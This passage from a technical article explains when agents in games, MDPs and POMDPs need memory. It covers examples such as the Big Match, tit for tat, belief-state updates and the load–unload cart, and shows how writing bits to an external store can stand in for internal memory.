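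When the agent also receives observations, n memory states no longer make the problem easier, because the agent may need all of them to store what it has seen. It is an open question whether more memory states would help. These results concern the difficulty of planning, not how much reward an agent loses without memory.

### Games with discounting

A second agent raises a different problem because it may respond to the first agent's past actions. In a stochastic game, two players see the current state and choose actions at the same time, and their actions together determine the reward and the next state. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, credit Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) with showing that in discounted zero-sum games, each player has an optimal strategy that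 depends only on the current state, even though the opponent may use the whole history.

The proof resembles the one for MDPs. As Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, sets it out, the maximum in the Bellman equation gives way to the value of a one-step game:

V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ]

The bracket is now a table with a row for each of Player 1's actions a and a column for each of Player 2's actions b. Its value, "val", is the highest expected payoff that Player 1 can guarantee by randomizing over rows. If each entry changes by at most some amount, the value also changes by at most that amount. The right-hand side is therefore still a contraction with a single fixed point. At every step, each player can play an optimal strategy for the current state's table.

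Such a strategy may have to randomise, because an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. In an MDP the table has only one column, so the player can take the best row without randomising.

### The Big Match

When payoffs are averaged over the long run instead of discounted, stationary strategies can fail completely. In the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, Player 2 picks 0 or 1 at each step and Player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning a point for each correct prediction. The first time Player 1 predicts 1, the score for every later step is fixed at one point if that prediction is right and zero if it is wrong.

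With discounting, Player 1 can guarantee an average of 0.5 by predicting 1 with a fixed probability. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, give this probability as λ/(1 + λ), where λ = 1 − γ, so it is 1/11 for γ = 0.9. It shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1, and in the limit no fixed probability guarantees a long-run average above 0. If Player 1 has any fixed positive chance of predicting 1, Player 2 can always pick 0, and Player 1 eventually freezes the game with a wrong prediction. If Player 1 never predicts 1, Player 2 can always pick 1, which makes every prediction wrong.

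Giving Player 1 a clock, so that the chance of predicting 1 can follow a schedule, does not help. If the schedule makes Player 1 certain to predict 1 eventually, Player 2 again picks 0 throughout. Otherwise, there is a time after which Player 1 will almost certainly never predict 1. Player 2 picks 0 until then and 1 afterwards, which keeps Player 1's average as close to 0 as Player 2 likes.

Blackwell and Ferguson found a successful strategy in 1968, which uses Player 2's past choices. Let m be the number of times Player 2 has picked 0 minus the number of times it has picked 1. Player 1 predicts 1 with probability

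1 / (m + M + 1)²

where M is a fixed positive whole number. With M = 9, the probability starts at 1/100. It falls to 1/400 once Player 2 has picked 0 ten more times than 1, and rises to 1 once Player 2 has picked 1 nine more times than 0. Renault explains the idea. When Player 2 often picks 0, Player 1 is scoring well and has little reason to take a risk. When Player 2 often picks 1, Player 1 scores badly, but a prediction of 1 is then more likely to be right. With a large enough M, Player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 0.5 as it likes. Player 2 needs no memory at all, since tossing a fair coin at each step holds Player 1 to 0.5.

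The number m can grow without limit, and later work has looked for smaller memories. According to *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, a clock alone or a finite memory alone is worthless to Player 1. Hansen and colleagues report that the two together are enough if Player 2 cannot see the memory. If Player 2 can see it, no finite memory guarantees an average above 0. In that case, a memory whose number of states grows like the logarithm of the number of steps is enough, in the Big Match and in every other finite zero-sum stochastic game.

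A finite MDP with average reward always has an optimal stationary policy, so the need for memory here comes from the opponent. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, extends this contrast to every averaging method that gives the same result when the first step is dropped. A single stationary policy is optimal in a finite MDP under all these methods, but under at least one of them, Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0 in the Big Match, even with complete memory.

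### Opponents that do not react

If the opponent's strategy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the game reduces to an MDP, as Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out. Let y(b | s) be the probability that the opponent takes action b in state s. The agent then faces the transition probabilities and rewards

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b y(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

r′(s, a) = Σ_b y(b | s) r(s, a, b)

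Both depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. The opponent is then one more source of chance in the environment, and the theorem applies.

In the Big Match, suppose that Player 2 picks 1 with a fixed probability q. Always predicting 0 earns Player 1 an average of 1 − q, while predicting 1 at the first step earns an expected average of q. Player 1 therefore does best by predicting 1 at once if q is above 0.5 and always predicting 0 if q is below 0.5, and neither strategy needs memory.

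This requires Player 1 to know q. Against a fixed but unknown opponent, Player 1 faces the same problem as the lever-puller, and memory may help again. Grand-Clément and Vieille ask how simple a strategy can be if it has to do well against every stationary opponent, for all discount factors close enough to 1. In the Big Match, Player 1 can toss a coin to choose the first prediction, then predict 0 at every later step. This earns 0.5 whatever q is, and Player 1 only has to distinguish the first step from the rest. If Player 2 has a suitable third action, knowing the step number is no longer enough, but a controller with two memory states that switches at a random time still works. Grand-Clément and Vieille also construct a game in which every near-optimal strategy must depend on the opponent's past actions.

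### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Memory has another use when the players' interests partly coincide. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The repeated game still has only one physical state, so a memoryless player cooperates with the same probability in every round.

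Defecting is always better against a memoryless player, since it earns 5 instead of 3 if that player cooperates, earns 1 instead of 0 if that player defects, and has no effect on later rounds. Two memoryless players who each respond as well as possible to the other therefore both defect and get 1 per round.

Conditional cooperation can change this, but it needs a record of the last move. The best-known example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. For an agent facing tit for tat, the game is an MDP whose state is the agent's own last move. With γ = 0.9, always cooperating is worth 30, always defecting is worth 14, and alternating between the two, starting with a defection, is worth 26.3. Cooperation is the best action in both states. After a defection, cooperating immediately earns 0 in that round but is worth 27 in total, while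 defecting once more and then cooperating is worth 25.3.

The best reply to tit for tat is "always cooperate", which uses no memory. But a player who always cooperates gives the other a reason to defect in every round, and gets nothing if the other does. Tit for tat uses its one bit of memory to make cooperation more rewarding for the other player.

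## What a memoryless agent loses when it cannot see the whole state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), several states may give the same observation, and a memoryless agent has to treat them alike. This does no harm if the same action is best in all of them. Otherwise the agent can do much worse than one that sees the state, and often much worse than one that gets the same observations but remembers past ones.

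### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, measure the loss in a problem with two states and two actions. Action A takes the agent to state 1 and action B takes it to state 2. The agent receives a reward of R if the action changes its state and −R if it does not. Both states give the same observation.

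With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the other state every time (needs sight) | 10 | 10 |
| Alternate, beginning with A | 8 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | −10 | −8 |

An agent that always chooses A moves at most once. At best it earns 1 and then −1 at every later step, for a value of 1 − 9 = −8. Always choosing B is no better, so no deterministic memoryless policy can get more than −8. An agent that alternates wastes at most its first step, so its value is at least −1 + 9 = 8.

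Singh and colleagues point out that raising R makes the losses as large as one likes, but it multiplies every figure in the table by the same number, so the source of the loss is more informative than its size. If the two starting states are equally likely, the alternating agent expects 9. No agent can do better without seeing the state, since its first action is a guess. An agent that sees the state gets 10, and one that flips a fair coin expects 0. Of that 10-point difference, 1 point is lost because the state is hidden and 9 because the agent forgets its last action. A clock would work as well as a memory here, because the agent could choose A at even steps and B at odd ones.

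### Where the proof breaks

The proof by values replaced a forecast based on the whole history with P(s′ | s, a). The same replacement fails when the agent sees only an observation, because the history can still affect the forecast. In the two-state problem, choosing A earns 1 if the last action was B and −1 if it was A, but the observation is the same in both cases. One could average the two cases, but the weights would depend on how often the agent is in each state. That depends on the policy, which the equation is supposed to find.

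The proof also relies on choosing the best action separately in each state and combining the choices. Here that gives B in state 1 and A in state 2, which the agent cannot follow because it cannot tell the states apart.

Only the last step of the proof by frequencies fails here. Every policy with memory still has a stationary counterpart with the same discounted frequencies, but that counterpart chooses its actions based on the state, which the agent cannot fully see. The counterpart of the alternating policy nearly always takes B in state 1 and A in state 2, so it also requires the agent to tell the two states apart.

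Learning programs that treat observations as states can go wrong in the same way. In another example from Singh and colleagues, two observations both lead to a third, with no reward. A reward of 2 reliably follows a step later if the program started from one of the first two observations, but not if it started from the other. A program that updates each estimate using only the next reward and the estimate for the next observation gives the first two observations the same value.

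### Why tossing a coin helps

In a discounted MDP, randomising cannot improve on the best deterministic policy. In the two-state problem it can. If the starting states are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p at every step, its value is

−9(2p − 1)²

The agent's value is −9 at p = 0 and p = 1 and rises to 0 at p = 0.5. The agent has to toss the coin at every step, because if it tosses once and then sticks to A or B, its value is still −9.

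The discounted frequencies explain the difference. The fair coin gives each action in each state a frequency of 2.5, exactly halfway between its frequencies under two other policies, always moving to the other state (worth 10) and always staying put (worth −10). An agent that can see the state would always move and wouldn't need the coin. If it can't see the state, it can't follow either policy, but it can still produce the halfway frequencies by flipping the coin.

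In the linear programme, hiding the state adds a constraint. The agent must choose A with the same probability in both states, which means that

x(1, A) x(2, B) = x(1, B) x(2, A)

This equation is nonlinear because it multiplies unknowns together. Its solutions form a curved surface within the flat-sided set of possible frequencies, and the best point on that surface need not be a corner. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) derives such constraints for a wide class of POMDPs.

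They also relate the need for randomness to the number of states that can give each observation. If the agent's action probabilities change at only one observation, the policy's value varies as a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can give that observation. If only one state can, the degree is at most 1, and the ratio always reaches its maximum at a policy that takes a single action there with certainty. At least one of the best memoryless policies is therefore deterministic wherever the observation reveals the state. In the earlier problem with a direct route and a detour, for example, going direct with probability p is worth (0.8901 − 0.3901p) / (1 − 0.45p), which increases all the way to p = 1. In the two-state problem the degree is 2, so the maximum can occur at a policy that randomizes.

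Müller and Montúfar cite a bound by Montúfar and Rauh on how many actions a memoryless agent needs for each observation. If k states can produce an observation, the agent has an optimal memoryless policy that uses at most k actions when it receives that observation, and some problems require all k. So if a robot has ten actions and cannot tell two corridors apart, it never needs to randomise among more than two of those actions in either corridor.

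Randomising also lets an agent escape from loops. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives an example in which an agent must take different actions in two states that look the same. Every deterministic memoryless policy reaches the goal with probability 0, while an agent that picks its actions at random has some chance. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent looking for a printer takes infinitely many steps on average under every deterministic memoryless policy.

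### No policy is best from every start

An MDP has a single memoryless policy that is best from every state, but a POMDP may not. In the two-state problem, the best memoryless policy for an agent that starts in state 2 chooses A with a probability of about 0.528. This policy is worth 0.028 from state 2, slightly more than the fair coin, but −0.083 from state 1, where the agent should favour B instead.

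A memoryless agent still has this problem when it can recognise its starting point. In an example similar to one by Singh and colleagues, an agent starts at one of two places that it can tell apart. Each place leads to a different hidden state, and the agent cannot tell the hidden states apart. In the first hidden state, action A earns 100 and action B loses 100. In the second, the rewards are reversed. Any change to a memoryless policy that raises the value of one starting place therefore lowers the value of the other by the same amount.

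"The best memoryless policy" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how much each starting point counts. One option is to fix the probabilities of the starting states. Singh and colleagues prefer the long-run average reward, which does not depend on the start if every policy keeps the agent returning to every state. They show that if each observation's discounted value is weighted by how often the observation occurs, the total is the average reward divided by 1 − γ for every policy, so both measures rank policies the same way. They admit that their definition is somewhat arbitrary, since the only reason to exclude policies with memory is to save computation.

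### Beliefs as states

An agent with memory can do better by keeping track of where it might be. Its belief state b gives the probability of each hidden state, given everything the agent has seen and done. After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the probability that the action leads to s′, and multiplying it by P(o | s′) gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall chance of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

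Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, work through a corridor of four cells with the goal in cell 3. The other three cells look the same. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability, then goes east twice without finding the goal:

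| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

To get the second row, the agent first predicts probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. It does not see the goal, so it then sets the third probability to 0 and divides each of the others by their sum, 0.667.

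After two moves, the agent is probably against the eastern wall. Going west would now reach the goal with probability 0.68, and going east with probability 0.22. A deterministic memoryless agent cannot switch to going west, because the cell looks the same as the one it started in.

Beliefs have the Markov property. The current belief and action determine the probability of each observation, and each observation leads to exactly one new belief, so the rest of the history does not help predict the next belief. The expected reward, Σₛ b(s) r(s, a), also depends only on the belief and the action. An agent that applies Bayes' rule to a correct model cannot choose what to believe, and its beliefs match the true probabilities. It is therefore not rewarded just for believing it is in a good state, though Kaelbling and colleagues note that it may look that way.

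A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, much as the lever-puller's problem became an MDP once its state included what it had learned. It has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. In the two-state problem, an agent following this policy takes B when it is certain it is in state 1 and A when it is certain it is in state 2. The value is 10 when the agent is certain of its state and 9 when it considers both states equally likely.

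This policy is memoryless in form, but the agent still has to remember its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses it to choose actions. The estimator needs the previous belief to compute the next one. If someone erased the belief after every move in the corridor, the agent would start again from equal thirds each time. It would go east every time, even when it was probably already at the eastern wall.

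Storing only the most probable state is not always enough. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a lost robot, which may do best to ask for directions or look for a landmark. The robot can decide whether asking is worthwhile only if it knows how uncertain it is.

### The cost of finding a good policy

The belief MDP has infinitely many states, which makes planning difficult. With a fixed number of steps, one can instead list every plan that specifies an action for each possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two observations, a five-step plan specifies 31 actions, so there are 2³¹ plans, more than two billion. Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the work by discarding plans that are not the best for any belief, but in the worst case the number left can still grow very quickly.

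How hard the task is depends on which policies one allows. These results concern the question of whether some allowed policy reaches a given value:

| Policies allowed | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Any policy, with the state visible | Polynomial time |
| Deterministic memoryless policies | NP-complete |
| Randomised memoryless policies | NP-hard and SQRT-SUM-hard, but in PSPACE |
| Any policy, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
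| Any policy, with no last step | Undecidable |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage, however long it takes. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2012), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, credit the result on deterministic memoryless policies to Littman's 1994 work and an earlier paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.

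Vlassis and colleagues prove their own results for an agent that observes nothing and must use the same action probabilities at every step. To show that choosing the best probabilities is NP-hard, they take a network in which every point has three neighbours. Action i takes the agent to point i, and the agent is penalized whenever it chooses the point where it already is or a neighbour of that point. It minimizes its average penalty by spreading its choices evenly over the largest set of points in which no two are neighbours. Finding the size of that largest set is a well-known NP-hard problem.

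A second construction shows where square roots come in. Suppose an agent is locked in one of two rooms, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. Key 1 opens room 1 and key 2 opens room 2. Each step in room 1 costs 1, each step in room 2 costs 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent with a memory tries key 2 and then key 1, at an expected cost of 1.95. The best memoryless agent tries key 2 with a probability of about 0.605 each time, and its expected cost is

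5(√1 + √2)² / 11 = 2.65

With n rooms, the lowest cost involves a sum of n square roots. Deciding whether a policy can meet a cost target is then at least as hard as SQRT-SUM, the problem of deciding whether √c₁ + … + √cₙ is at most d for given whole numbers. This is difficult because the sum and d may agree to a great many decimal places. When Vlassis and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that SQRT-SUM is even in NP.

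*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) cites a more exact result. Even for memoryless policies, deciding whether a target can be reached with a given probability is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The paper itself shows that deciding whether the probability can come arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete for policies with a fixed amount of memory. For policies with unlimited memory, that question is undecidable.

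Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the agent cannot see the whole state. They also showed that, even with unlimited time to compute beforehand, an agent probably cannot follow an optimal policy with a reasonable amount of memory and calculation at each step.

Planning is easier under some forms of partial observation. Bovy and colleagues consider agents that at each step see either the exact state or nothing. Each sighting resets the agent's belief, so a deterministic policy needs only the last state seen, when the agent saw it and the current time. Planning for a fixed number of steps is then NP-complete. If the agent can also receive partial clues between sightings, the problem is PSPACE-hard again.

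Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) showed in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that when there is no last step, no algorithm can determine for every POMDP whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold, even with discounting. A later paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to approximate answers, but only for undiscounted objectives. With discounting, the best value can be approximated by ignoring the distant future. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 88 steps changes the total by less than 0.001, so a very long but finite calculation can get that close to the best value.

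### Searching for memoryless policies

These results describe the worst case, and a program may still find good memoryless policies quickly in ordinary problems. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) adapts Howard's policy improvement to problems with a fixed number of steps. The policies are deterministic and use the current observation and the time.

In an MDP, one can improve the action in every state at once. With hidden states the improvements interfere. A new action at step 5 changes which states the agent is likely to be in at step 6, and so what each observation means there. It also changes the value of the actions at step 4. The method therefore changes one step at a time. For each observation at that step, it chooses the action with the highest value

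Q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o) Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and P(s | o) is the probability of state s behind observation o at that step. The method then updates whichever of the two quantities it needs next. By sweeping forwards through the steps and then backwards, it has to update only one of them, for one step, each time.

The method never makes a change that lowers the value, and it stops when no change at a single step would help. The result is only a local optimum, since changing several steps together might still do better. Müller and Montúfar explain that local optima of this general sort arise from hidden states. Under mild conditions, small changes can improve any suboptimal policy in an MDP, whereas a POMDP can have several suboptimal policies that small changes cannot improve.

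Van Zuijlen and Antunes tested the method on randomly generated problems. It took 0.7 seconds on one with 200 states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps. A policy gradient method, which adjusts all the action probabilities together in small steps, took 516 seconds to reach the same value. The method took 15 seconds on a problem with 500 states, 100 observations, 100 actions and 50 steps. In a much smaller problem, they could check all 16.8 million policies, and the method had found the best one.

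These times measure how fast the method finds a memoryless policy. Van Zuijlen and Antunes compared it only with other memoryless methods, so the times don't measure how much the agent loses by having no memory. To indicate the size of that loss, they cite a study by Cohen and Parmentier in which memoryless policies came within 20 per cent of the optimal value in 60 per cent of a large set of test problems.

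### How much memory is worth in test problems

Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, trained memoryless policies on four problems from earlier papers. They used the learning algorithm Sarsa(λ), which credits each reward to actions taken many steps earlier as well as to the latest one. This helps avoid the error of algorithms that look only one step ahead.

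| Problem | Measure | Memoryless policy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 46 starting cells | Total steps to the goal from all starts | 416 | 404 with full sight |
| Office with 89 states | Runs that reach the goal within 251 steps | 77% | 44.6% and 58.6% with memory |
| Grid with 11 states | Average reward per step | 0.024 | 0.11 to 0.12 with memory |
| Shuttle between two space stations | Average reward per step | 1.02 | 1.81 with memory |

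In the larger grid, the agent sees only the eight cells around it, and many cells look alike. It still takes only 3 per cent more steps than an agent that knows its position. There are about 10¹⁸ deterministic memoryless policies for this grid, but the program found one as good as the best, which Littman had identified earlier with a computationally intensive search.

An agent can always ignore what it remembers, so the office result does not mean that memory is harmful. The policies with memory came from approximate planning methods, and the simpler search happened to find a better policy. Even so, one of the policies with memory reached the goal in a median of 51 steps, compared with 73 for the memoryless policy.

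In the grid with 11 states, the agent can detect only the goal, a penalty cell, and walls to its left and right. Three cells have a wall or obstacle on the left only, so they look the same. One of them is just to the left of the penalty cell, so the best deterministic memoryless policy goes north there instead of east, and must therefore go north in the other two as well. In the top left corner, this makes the agent keep bumping into the wall until it slips sideways by chance.

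Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, let the agent randomise in the same grid. This raised its average reward from 0.024 to 0.047, still less than half of what a policy with memory earned. Randomising helped more in a problem where the agent assigns jobs to three servers and sees only the type of the next job, not how busy the servers are. Sending every job to the server designed for its type succeeds 87 per cent of the time. The learned policy sends about a quarter of the most common jobs to the server for the rarest type and succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

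Remembering one or two previous observations was enough to close the gap in both of Loch and Singh's difficult problems. When the agent in the small grid could use its previous observation as well as the current one, its average reward rose from 0.024 to 0.112, about what policies with full belief states earned. In the shuttle problem, adding one previous observation raised the average from 1.02 to 1.37, and adding two raised it to 1.80.

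## How writing to the environment replaces memory

An agent can use its past without remembering it if the past leaves a mark the agent can see. The builder's wall was such a mark, because the courses already laid showed how far the work had got. In the two-state problem, no action leaves a visible trace, so the agent has to make one deliberately by writing to something outside itself that it can read at the next step.

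### Adding a store to a POMDP

Take any POMDP and add a store with a finite number of possible contents, such as a switch or a row of bits. The agent's input changes from an observation o to a pair (o, m), where m is the current content of the store. Its output changes from an action a to a pair (a, w), where w is an instruction to the store. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The agent sees (o, m) and chooses (a, w) with probability π(a, w | o, m).
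2. The environment responds to a as before, with a reward r, a new state and a new observation o′.
3. The store responds to w, and its content becomes m′.
4. The agent sees (o′, m′) and chooses again.

The policy is memoryless because it depends only on the current pair.

In 1993, Littman described a hypothetical agent of this kind that learns to control a few external bits. Littman's later work searched for such policies with a program that was given the whole POMDP, and Martín, in a 1998 thesis, had agents learn them without a model. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) then applied more standard learning algorithms. They call the approach stigmergic, after stigmergy, the process in which the results of an insect's activity prompt further activity. One of their everyday examples is putting a book by the door to remember to take it to work.

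The general definition comes from a second 2020 paper by the group behind reward machines, *The Act of Remembering* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020). It describes a store by its possible contents M, its instructions W, a distribution η for the starting content, and a rule

Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

for the probability of each new content. Because the rule can involve chance, the definition covers stores that sometimes fail. The rule can also use the events of the current step, so a store can copy an observation instead of taking dictation. These are the main kinds:

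| Store | What it holds | What the agent can tell it |
|---|---|---|
| k bits | Any string of k bits | Any of 2ᵏ strings to write |
| Recent observations | The last k observations | Nothing, since it saves every one |
| Chosen observations | The last k observations that the agent saved | Save or don't save |
| Chosen observations and actions | The same, with the action taken each time | Save or don't save |

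The choice of memory matters because an agent can store false information in bits. In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a force pulls an agent downwards until it presses a button, and the agent cannot sense whether the force is on. One bit is enough to record this, but the agent can write "off" before it has pressed the button. An agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule cannot mislead itself in this way, and an agent that stores observations it selects cannot record an event that never happened.

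*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to marks that an agent leaves unintentionally. The paper proves that if one observation guarantees that another came earlier, at least one observation can be dropped from the history without losing any information about the next observation.

### The load–unload cart

Peshkin and colleagues illustrate the construction with a cart on a track of five locations. The cart starts empty at the left end, picks up a load at the right end and earns a reward when it brings the load back. It cannot see whether it is loaded. Suppose it can recognise the two ends, but the three locations between them look alike, as they do to the agent in *Learning What to Memorize* (2021), which senses only nearby walls.

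Without a store, the cart must behave the same way in the middle of the track whether it is loaded or not, so a deterministic memoryless policy never completes the trip. The best randomised policy turns round at the ends and chooses its direction by a fair coin toss at each step between them. It takes 32 moves on average, compared with 8 for the shortest trip.

One bit is enough to achieve the shortest trip:

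| Observation | Bit | Move | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0 | Right | 1 |
| Left end | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | Right | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | Left | 0 |
| Right end | 1 | Left | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | Left | 0 |

The cart writes 1 at the left end, then moves right through the middle, rewriting the 1 at each step. At the right end it writes 0 and turns round, then moves left, reading 0 at each step, until it is back at the start. At the third middle location, the track looks the same on the way out as on the way back, so the cart can choose its direction only by reading the bit.

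The bit is briefly out of date when the cart arrives at the right end and picks up its load. It is still 1 because the cart wrote it before observing the right end. This does no harm, since the observation "right end" already implies that the cart is loaded. At each end, the cart's action doesn't depend on the bit.

*Search and Explore* (2023) uses this kind of redundancy to speed up planning by limiting the number of memory states separately for each observation. Here the cart needs two memory states in the middle and one at each end. Each row of the table has four options, since there are two moves and two possible writes, so cutting the full table from six rows to four reduces the number of ways to fill it from 4⁶ = 4,096 to 4⁴ = 256. A second bit would not shorten the trip. *Learning from Scarce Experience* also describes more than two memory states as superfluous, in a version where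 the cart delivers as many loads as it can in 100 steps.

### One bit in the two-state problem

In the two-state problem, the agent earns 1 for changing its state and loses 1 for staying put, and it always sees the same observation. With one bit, the following policy alternates between the two actions:

- If the bit is 0, choose A and write 1.
- If the bit is 1, choose B and write 0.

With equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.9, this policy's expected discounted return is 9, the most an agent with perfect memory can get. After the first action, the bit identifies the state, because A always leads to state 1 and B to state 2.

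This value assumes that the store is reliable. If each written bit flips with probability ε before the agent reads it, the agent takes the wrong action with probability ε at every step after the first, and the policy is worth 9(1 − 2ε). An error rate of 10 per cent lowers the value to 7.2, and at 50 per cent the bit carries no information. An error only delays the load–unload cart, which may turn round too early but writes the correct bit again when it reaches either end.

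### Why a store is equivalent to internal memory

A finite-state controller keeps its memory inside the agent, as one of n memory states. When the observation is o and the memory state is m, the controller takes action a with probability c(a | o, m). Its memory state then becomes m′ with probability u(m′ | o, m, a).

Suppose we have a memoryless policy π with L writable bits, where w is the string that the agent writes. To turn it into a controller, let each of the 2ᴸ possible strings be a memory state, and set

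c(a | o, m) = Σ_w π(a, w | o, m)

u(w | o, m, a) = π(a, w | o, m) / c(a | o, m)

The controller draws an action, then a new memory state given that action. If c(a | o, m) is 0, the controller never takes action a at (o, m), so the rule for drawing the new memory state can be anything in that case.

For the other direction, suppose we have a controller with n memory states. Give each state its own string of bits. L bits make 2ᴸ strings, so this takes L = ⌈log₂ n⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up. A controller with five memory states needs three bits and leaves three strings unused. Then set

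π(a, w | o, m) = c(a | o, m) × u(w | o, m, a)

In both directions, the two agents start with the same memory content and, given the same o and m, choose each combination of action and new content with the same probability. The environment responds only to the state and the action, so if the probabilities of each state, observation and memory content match at one step, they also match at the next. By induction, the agents behave identically throughout and earn the same rewards.

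*Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) proves that a controller with k memory states for a POMDP is equivalent to a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP. The larger POMDP consists of k copies of the original, one for each memory state. The agent can see which copy it is in, and with each action it also chooses which copy to move to.

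An agent without internal memory can do everything it could do with that memory if it can write as many bits to its environment and read them back reliably at the next step, because the mathematics is the same whether the bits are stored in the agent or outside it.

The match is exact only if the agent can write and act in the same step, and if what it writes can depend on the action it takes. Junges and colleagues point out that some definitions of a controller drop the second condition. Under those definitions, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between A and B could not record which one it took.

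Definitions also differ in when memory is updated. Some controllers update their memory after seeing the next observation, whereas an agent with a store writes before seeing it. If the update depends only on the old memory state and the new observation, the agent can leave the old memory state in the store and work out the new one when the observation arrives. If the update also depends on the last action, the store must hold that action too. Alternatively, Junges and colleagues suggest inserting an extra step after each action to update the memory.

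*Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues, 1999) represents a policy as a graph in which each node has its own action probabilities and each observation leads to another node. Even a memoryless policy may need as many nodes as there are observations, because the node has to record the current observation as well as the past. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999) avoids this by letting the action depend on both the observation and the memory, as it does with a store.

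Lusena and colleagues also note that the hardness results for memoryless policies still apply to policies with k memory states, because finding the best such policy is the same as finding the best memoryless policy for a larger POMDP. The number of candidate policies also grows quickly with memory. The load–unload cart has 8 deterministic policies with no bits of memory, 4,096 with one and about 69 billion with two.

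### Separate and combined writing

Peshkin and colleagues compare two ways of giving an agent L bits. In the combined design, which the examples above use, the agent moves and writes in the same step. Every move comes in 2ᴸ versions, one for each string it could write. In the separate design, the agent either moves or changes one bit, which adds only L actions. For the cart, with two moves and three observations, the numbers are:

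| Bits | Actions, separate | Actions, combined | Possible inputs in either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 | 48 |
| 10 | 12 | 2,048 | 3,072 |

The separate design keeps the list of actions short but doesn't reduce the number of inputs for which the agent must choose an action.

Making writes separate actions also adds steps. If the bit starts at 1, the cart can make its trip with a single write, at the right end, so the trip takes 9 steps instead of 8. Peshkin and colleagues report the same optimal length for their experiments, which used separate actions. If the cart earns a reward of 1 on its last move and the discount factor is 0.9, the extra step lowers the value of the trip from 0.478 to 0.430. Changing several bits can take several steps. Peshkin and colleagues still usually prefer the separate design because it is simpler, and they suggest not discounting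 the write steps.

That removes the penalty for delay, but the separate design can also make some behaviour impossible. In the two-state problem, the observation never changes, and a move doesn't change the store. After choosing A, the agent therefore gets the same input as before, so a deterministic policy will keep choosing A forever, however many bits the store has. The cart avoids this problem because its moves change its observations.

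### How much the store must hold

A store is large enough if it lets the agent act as well as an agent that remembers everything. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, so Toro Icarte and colleagues define "sufficiently expressive" in terms of beliefs. They require that some rule f(m, o, a) for choosing what to write never leaves the store with the same content after two histories that end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs.

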